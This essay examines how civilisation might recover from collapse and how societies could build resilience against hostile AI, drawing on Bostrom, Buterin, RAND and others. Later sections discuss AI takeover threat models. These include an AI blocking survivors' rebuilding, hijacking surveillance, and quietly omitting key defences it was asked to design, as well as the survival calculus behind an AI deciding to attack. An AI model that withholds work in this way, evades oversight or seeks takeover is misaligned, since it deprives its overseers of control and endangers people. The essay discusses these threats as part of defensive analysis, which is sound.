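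Even so, a world that kept half its harvest could feed billions of people, especially if they ate the maize and soybeans that now go to animals. Rodriguez cites an estimate that traditional farming could support up to 3 billion people. The immediate problem would be getting food to cities without fuel or payments, since the world's food reserves normally last only four to seven months. Some long-distance trade might continue. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports because of lower harvests, but its model does not show whether ships would still sail.

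### Skills that books do not teach

Survivors of a collapse would need to know how to get food where they live. Rodriguez gives the example of the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Between 1 and 2 billion people today live by subsistence farming, and many of them already have the skills they would need. Others could learn while living on leftover supplies, which she estimates would last between one and ten years for a population of hundreds of millions or fewer.

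Industrial skills would be easier to lose. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete after the fall of Rome and did not master it again until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Rodriguez thinks books would prevent a loss on that scale. Paper can last for centuries in a dry climate, and some 80,000 of the world's roughly 2.6 million libraries are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

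Books would help most with simple, valuable knowledge, such as how to purify water, rotate crops or treat diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water. They would help less with surgery or precision engineering, which people learn mainly by practice. Much recent technical knowledge exists only on computers, so survivors would need electricity and working machines to read it.

### Coal and metal

Britain industrialised with coal that was close to the surface, and miners have since used up much of the easiest coal. An *Aeon* essay, reposted as *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), argues that a society without cheap coal might never get past the first steam engines. Those engines wasted most of their fuel, and engineers could afford to improve them only because coal was cheap.

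Rodriguez replies that plenty of accessible coal remains. One surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tonnes in 2018, twice as much as Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also burn wood or turn it into charcoal.

Wood would be a poor substitute on a large scale. If a hectare of woodland grows 5 tonnes of wood a year, and wood holds 60 per cent as much energy per tonne as coal, matching Britain's 50 million tonnes of coal would take about 17 million hectares, nearly three-quarters of Great Britain. Recovery might therefore depend on whether survivors lived near one of the remaining coalfields or could use water and wind power.

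Metal is less of a problem, because the ruins of cities would contain huge amounts of it, already refined. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times, but perhaps not many. This matters because a civilisation that recovered fully would also regain the ability to destroy itself. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology to that level.

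### Islands as refuges

Civilisation could recover sooner if islands kept some government and industry going. New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared 38 island countries to see which could best survive a long loss of sunlight. They ranked Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the most likely to keep feeding their people.

A country that can feed its people may still be unable to keep its industry running. New Zealand exports a lot of food, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel. If those imports stopped, tractors and lorries would run short of fuel within months unless the country made its own or traded with Australia.

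Governments could also build special refuges. Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford University, argued in 2015 that these would make a difference in relatively few disasters, partly because submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some protection. Isolation has kept out pandemics, but it would be less useful against a hostile AI that could search for refuges.

### If the AI is still there

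Most research on recovery assumes that the disaster is over. Rodriguez explicitly did not consider a second catastrophe, and the Black Death could not react to Europeans' efforts to rebuild. A hostile AI that survived the collapse might stop working when industry did, ignore the survivors, or try to keep them from rebuilding.

The evidence about recovery is best for the case where the AI stops working. An AI that destroyed industry while it still needed people would eventually shut down. The survivors would then be in much the same position as after a war, so the estimates of food and recovery times would apply. The remaining danger would be that people who repaired old computers might restart a stored copy of the AI.

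An AI with its own industry might ignore survivors who were not in its way. A million people each farming half a hectare would need about 0.03 per cent of today's cropland. The food studies can help to show whether such a group could live, but not whether an AI would leave it alone. If the AI took the best land, coal and metal, the survivors might never industrialise again, in which case humanity would have avoided extinction but lost control of its future.

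There is no direct evidence of how rebuilding would go if an AI tried to block it, though Germany after 1945 offers a distant comparison. In March 1946 the occupying powers planned to limit German heavy industry to about half its 1938 level. Western governments changed their minds over the next few years, partly because they wanted a strong West Germany against the Soviet Union. Germany's recovery depended on the victors allowing it as well as on its workers and machines.

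Survivors who wanted to avoid notice would face a difficult choice. Small farming villages are fairly easy to hide, but furnaces, power lines and radio signals are not, and groups that stayed hidden could not trade or share skills. The AI would not need to find everyone to prevent recovery. Suppose rebuilding takes 300 years without interruption, and each attack sends the survivors back to the beginning:

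| Chance of an attack each year | Average time until recovery |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 350 years |
| 1% | 1,900 years |
| 2% | 21,000 years |

The numbers are invented, but they show that even rare attacks could delay recovery for longer than any civilisation has lasted. How often an AI would attack would depend on its goals and how well its machines lasted, so the frequency cannot be estimated from studies of past collapses or future harvests.

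## What would make civilisation harder to destroy?

Civilisation could take centuries to recover from a collapse even if no AI interfered, so preventing a collapse matters a great deal. People who study the problem disagree about how to do this. Some would watch for anyone preparing a catastrophe, some would make society harder to damage, and others think the only real protection is to stop building more powerful AI.

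### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for inventions that help people, or grey, for those that do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

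Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines a world where physics is different and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physics students would eventually work out the method, so governments couldn't keep it secret, and the police couldn't confiscate all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be more than 8,200 people, each able to destroy a city.

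Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, police cannot reliably stop every small group from doing something terrible, and no institution can make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. The world would need both abilities if someone invented what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

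Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. If this cost about $140 per person a year, watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world output. He does not recommend it, and he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. He warns that it could protect dictators from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative.

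Universal surveillance might stop a person from using AI to build a weapon. It would be much less suitable as a defence against a hostile AI, because an AI that broke into the system would know where everyone was and who was organising resistance.

### Armour instead of surveillance

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technologies that protect people, as long as they do not concentrate power. He gives three reasons for caution about central control: governments may have funded the research that caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though this remains unproven; the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne; and compulsory measures caused a political backlash.

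He applied the idea to hostile AI in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, an AI kills most people in 2030 with engineered diseases and hunts down the survivors with drones. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario gives the AI extraordinary new technology while everyone else's defences barely improve. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and isolation by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5. Together these would cut it by

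4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Someone with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would lower that to about 0.8, and an outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person. But the 18 comes from multiplying three guessed factors, and the result depends heavily on those guesses. If the factors were 2, 1.5 and 1.2, transmission would fall only 3.6-fold. That would have stopped the original COVID-19 virus, with about 3 new infections per patient, but each measles patient would still infect about 4 people.

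Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but argues that even an incomplete defence could deter one, since a powerful AI might not risk an attack that could partly fail. The defence would work only if the AI does not control the local authorities that provide security, cannot disable every country's defences by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they have nothing to fear.

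Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt society can rely on making the models themselves safe. They also criticise opponents of the AI industry who focus mainly on slowing it down.

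They made this argument while launching an organisation to research resilience, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Resilience work is also beginning to attract funding. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". In October 2025, the foundation announced a commitment of the same size that also covered medical research, so the share for resilience may be much smaller.

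### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" to mean measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing which AI systems exist or who has them. They think adaptation will matter more as AI becomes cheaper to train, because small developers may leave out safeguards and users can sometimes remove them.

Road safety is an encouraging example. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But this took decades, and a hostile AI, unlike a car, could try to get round the safeguards.

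There are three points at which people can adapt. They can make a harmful use of AI less likely, stop it from succeeding, or limit the damage if it succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues apply this to a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal a weapon design and sell it to a foreign state:

| Step | What the company or government could do |
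|---|---|
| Avoid | Hide staff names and contact details, and punish offenders |
| Defend | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open secret files |
| Remedy | Keep false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer cannot trust what it receives |

The company should not stop at the first two steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the criminal sends 1,000 emails and each has a 2 per cent chance of fooling someone. Hiding contact details halves the number of emails, and training cuts each one's chance of success to 0.5 per cent. The expected number of victims falls from 20 to 2.5, but there is still a 92 per cent chance that at least one person is fooled. Requiring a colleague's approval and planting false designs would then matter more than further training.

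The same approach works for an attack on the power grid, where the remedies include duplicate equipment and plans for rapid repair. The approach has to change for a hostile AI, because the threat of prison would not deter one, though denying it access to machines and money might.

### Measuring preparedness

Governments also need to know where they are weakest. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring three things about a country. Vulnerability covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity is what the country could use straight after a shock, such as medical stockpiles and cybersecurity staff. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as security standards and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

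They tried this on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of purchases and the government's own cybersecurity. But they could not say whether Australia was prepared enough, because nobody has defined how much preparation is enough.

A good score may not predict a good response. One of the framework's sources, the 2019 Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had many more COVID-19 deaths per person than countries such as New Zealand and South Korea. The framework is probably more useful for finding specific gaps than for ranking countries.

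### Fixing software before an attacker finds the flaws

AI can find and fix flaws in code. In August 2025 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of a contest for systems that do this without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software. The average cost was about $152 per task, so finding flaws is becoming cheap for defenders as well as attackers.

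Getting people to install the fixes is harder. The NotPetya malware spread in 2017 partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. Power stations and waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a machine. By November 2026 companies were fixing flaws much faster, but some hurried updates had caused outages.

For the most important systems, programmers can prove mathematically that software does what its specification says. In a DARPA project, professional hackers with access to one part of a pilotless helicopter's computer could not break into the rest, because the computer's core software had such a proof. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI could make such proofs far less work, which is one reason Buterin expects cybersecurity eventually to favour defenders. He accepts that an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent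 AI that finds flaws would have the advantage at first. A proof does not protect a system if the specification is wrong or someone bribes an operator.

Buterin suggests making owners legally liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a stronger reason to prevent this. Liability would apply to companies that have no other contact with AI developers, but it would do little about armed forces, which governments tend to exempt from such laws.

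### Running the grid by hand

In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within six hours, largely by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls, which they knew how to use.

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, wants operators to keep the ability to run their systems manually as they adopt AI. He warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that failures will be extremely hard to deal with if engineers redesign a system so that it cannot work without AI. Manual methods are less efficient, and companies have to pay to keep them alongside the automated ones. A company that dropped them to save money would seem better run until it needed them.

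The United States is probably moving in the wrong direction. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), says that AI is rapidly becoming central to how American critical infrastructure works, and that companies are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks.

Manual control cannot replace a large transformer that an attacker has destroyed, but a spare can. In 2012, crews on an American government project moved three specially designed spares from St Louis to Houston by road and had them working in less than a week. Unlike most defences against a hostile AI, a transformer in a warehouse is not connected to anything the AI could hack. A large transformer costs several million dollars, so 50 spares at $5 million each would cost $250 million. But factories are already struggling to fill ordinary orders, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated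 that American supply would fall about 30 per cent short of demand in 2025.

### Detecting disease and blocking its spread

An engineered disease might spread for weeks before doctors noticed, especially if its first symptoms were mild. Testing sewage can reveal an outbreak earlier. In 2022 British officials found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis, and offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged 1 to 9.

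Those officials knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown one, laboratories have to read all the genetic material in a sample and look for sequences that are new or becoming more common suspiciously fast. SecureBio, which helped create the virology test for AI models, does this with sewage from several American cities. This costs more than an ordinary test, and monitoring a few cities cannot provide worldwide warning. A hostile AI might also tamper with the results, so it would help if independent laboratories could test the same samples.

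A warning is most useful if people can keep working safely. Reusable respirators are one of the cheapest ways to keep essential services running in a deadly pandemic. Under American workplace rules, a well-fitted respirator should cut exposure by at least 90 per cent. In March 2020 the American national stockpile held only about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion respirators officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Reusable rubber respirators would be easier to stockpile than disposable ones because each can last for months. If one cost $40, a country could equip 5 million power, water, food and health workers for $200 million, plus the cost of spare filters.

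Cleaner indoor air would protect people who did not yet know there was an outbreak. Ventilation and filters remove germs from the air, and ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can kill them. In a study at a Lima hospital, researchers piped air from tuberculosis wards to guinea pigs. About 35 per cent of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5 per cent when ultraviolet lamps were on. This reduction is close to the factor of 4 in Buterin's estimate.

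People are harder to protect than caged animals, because they also meet on buses and at home. In a trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, ultraviolet lamps reduced respiratory infections by about 12 per cent at best. Lamps or filters in a few rooms may achieve little, and the large reductions Buterin hopes for would probably require them in most shared buildings. In 2023, American engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but it is voluntary.

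### Food for a year

Stored wheat is cheap insurance. About 225 kilograms provides an adult's calories for a year. At $250 a tonne, a year's supply for a country of 10 million people would cost about $560 million, not counting storage. Finland keeps enough grain for at least six months, and Norway began rebuilding its reserve in 2024, aiming for three months' supply by the end of the decade.

The world could not quickly stockpile a year's wheat for everyone. That would take more than 1.8 billion tonnes, over two full harvests, and buying it in a hurry would push up prices for the poorest people. Reserves can give farmers time to plant different crops or return to older methods, but they cannot feed people through ten years without enough sunlight.

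Emergency foods such as seaweed could last longer, but most are still plans or small projects. Food stocks spread across many towns would be more useful against a hostile AI than a few large ones, because the AI would have to find and destroy them all, and people could reach them without long-distance transport.

### A selfish reason to prepare

Governments often neglect precautions that bring no obvious benefit. Jackson argues that resilience could also help a country compete. He expects AI accidents to be frequent, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another. A country's net gain from AI is then the benefits minus the damage from accidents.

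Suppose AI brings a country benefits worth 100 a year. The first country to get advanced AI loses 98 a year to accidents and attacks, which leaves 2. A more resilient country starts five years later but loses only 93, which leaves 7. Two years after starting, the second country has gained as much in total as the first, and from then on it is ahead. It catches up this quickly because the damage is nearly as large as the benefits. If the first country lost only 20 a year and the second lost 19, the second would take 400 years to catch up.

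American and Chinese national AI strategies both mention managing risk, but Jackson found that neither treats it as a source of national advantage. He recommends measures at every level. People could keep some money where their AI assistant cannot reach it. Companies could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. Data centres could develop ways to isolate one customer's AI without shutting down everything else in the building.

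Most of these measures work even if nobody knows who caused an incident. This helps because officials in RAND's exercise struggled to choose a response until they knew whether China, terrorists or an AI had attacked. Jackson's argument supports preparing for a more dangerous world, but he deliberately set aside the most extreme scenarios, including extinction, so it does not show that preparation would defeat an AI trying to take over.

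### Could a superintelligence defeat every defence?

Some researchers think the measures described so far miss the main danger. Krueger (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who runs a non-profit on AI risk, thinks human extinction may be more likely than not without a change of course. He argues that resilience efforts mean nothing if humanity dies out, and that only an international ban on developing more powerful AI would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

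Some AI safety researchers have explained why defences might fail. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) discusses Buterin's essay. In it, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that people could block any particular method of attack if they prepared carefully. But he expected the best AI systems to design the defences, and if those systems were misaligned, they could leave out whatever would stop them. Abram Demski added that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any people could think of. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that society would build the defences in time, since it seldom does so even after a disaster.

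Tom Davidson of Forethought was more hopeful. He suggested in the same discussion that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts make their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would suggest it was holding back. Kokotajlo replied that the company's staff would probably disagree about what the omission meant. An AI could work hard on many impressive defences and neglect only the few that mattered.

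This objection is strong against defences that people cannot check for themselves, such as a complicated vaccine or a million lines of security software. It is weaker against a respirator, a manual switch or a shed full of grain, which people understood long before AI existed and can test without its help.

### Time and deterrence

Resilience could help even if it would not defeat a superintelligence. An attack that takes months instead of days gives people a chance to discover it and cut off the AI's electricity. Buterin also thinks that preparation makes an attack less attractive, but this depends on the AI's alternatives. Suppose an AI cares only about survival and expects a 35 per cent chance of surviving undetected if it waits. If defences cut an attack's chance of success from 90 to 50 per cent, the AI would still do better by attacking. To deter it, people would have to reduce the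 attack's chance of success below 35 per cent or offer the AI a safer alternative.

The benefits in other disasters are more certain. Clean air would reduce ordinary flu, and spare transformers would help after a storm, as grain would after a volcanic eruption. Much of the spending could therefore be worthwhile even if no AI turned hostile. A ban on more powerful AI would be a great loss if the danger turned out to be small, because people would go without the medicines and other benefits that such systems might have produced.

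A ban would also be hard to enforce. Buterin considers armed forces the most likely source of a catastrophic AI and expects governments to exempt them from safety rules. If stronger action became necessary, he would support a temporary pause that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way would be to build large AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use each week. Nobody has put such a system in place, and older chips would keep running without approval.

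### Which argument fits which AI?

The case for resilience is stronger than the case for banning more powerful models when the threat comes from accidents, criminals or AI agents like those of 2026. Companies have already released the models that these criminals and agents use, so a ban would come too late. Many of the attacks will also probably exploit known weaknesses, which defenders can fix at a reasonable cost.

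The arguments are more evenly matched for AI that could do the work of enormous numbers of skilled people but still needed human workers. Manual controls and scattered food stores could keep society going long enough to shut such an AI down, and by attacking, it would risk losing its own electricity. But it could attack many systems at once, and its developers might already have asked it to design the defences. Slowing AI development would be valuable in this case mainly because warehouses, factories and building repairs take years, and AI could otherwise improve faster than people could complete them.

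Krueger's and Kokotajlo's arguments are most persuasive for a superintelligence that had its own factories and robots. It could wait for food stores to run out, and nobody could stop it by switching off a power station. Buterin's defences might still work if other AI systems of similar strength were on people's side. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead might be enough for a misaligned AI to win, but Davidson thinks such a lead would matter less because taking over the physical world would take years. If no trustworthy AI were close behind, stopping development before such a superintelligence existed would protect people much better than anything they could build afterwards.
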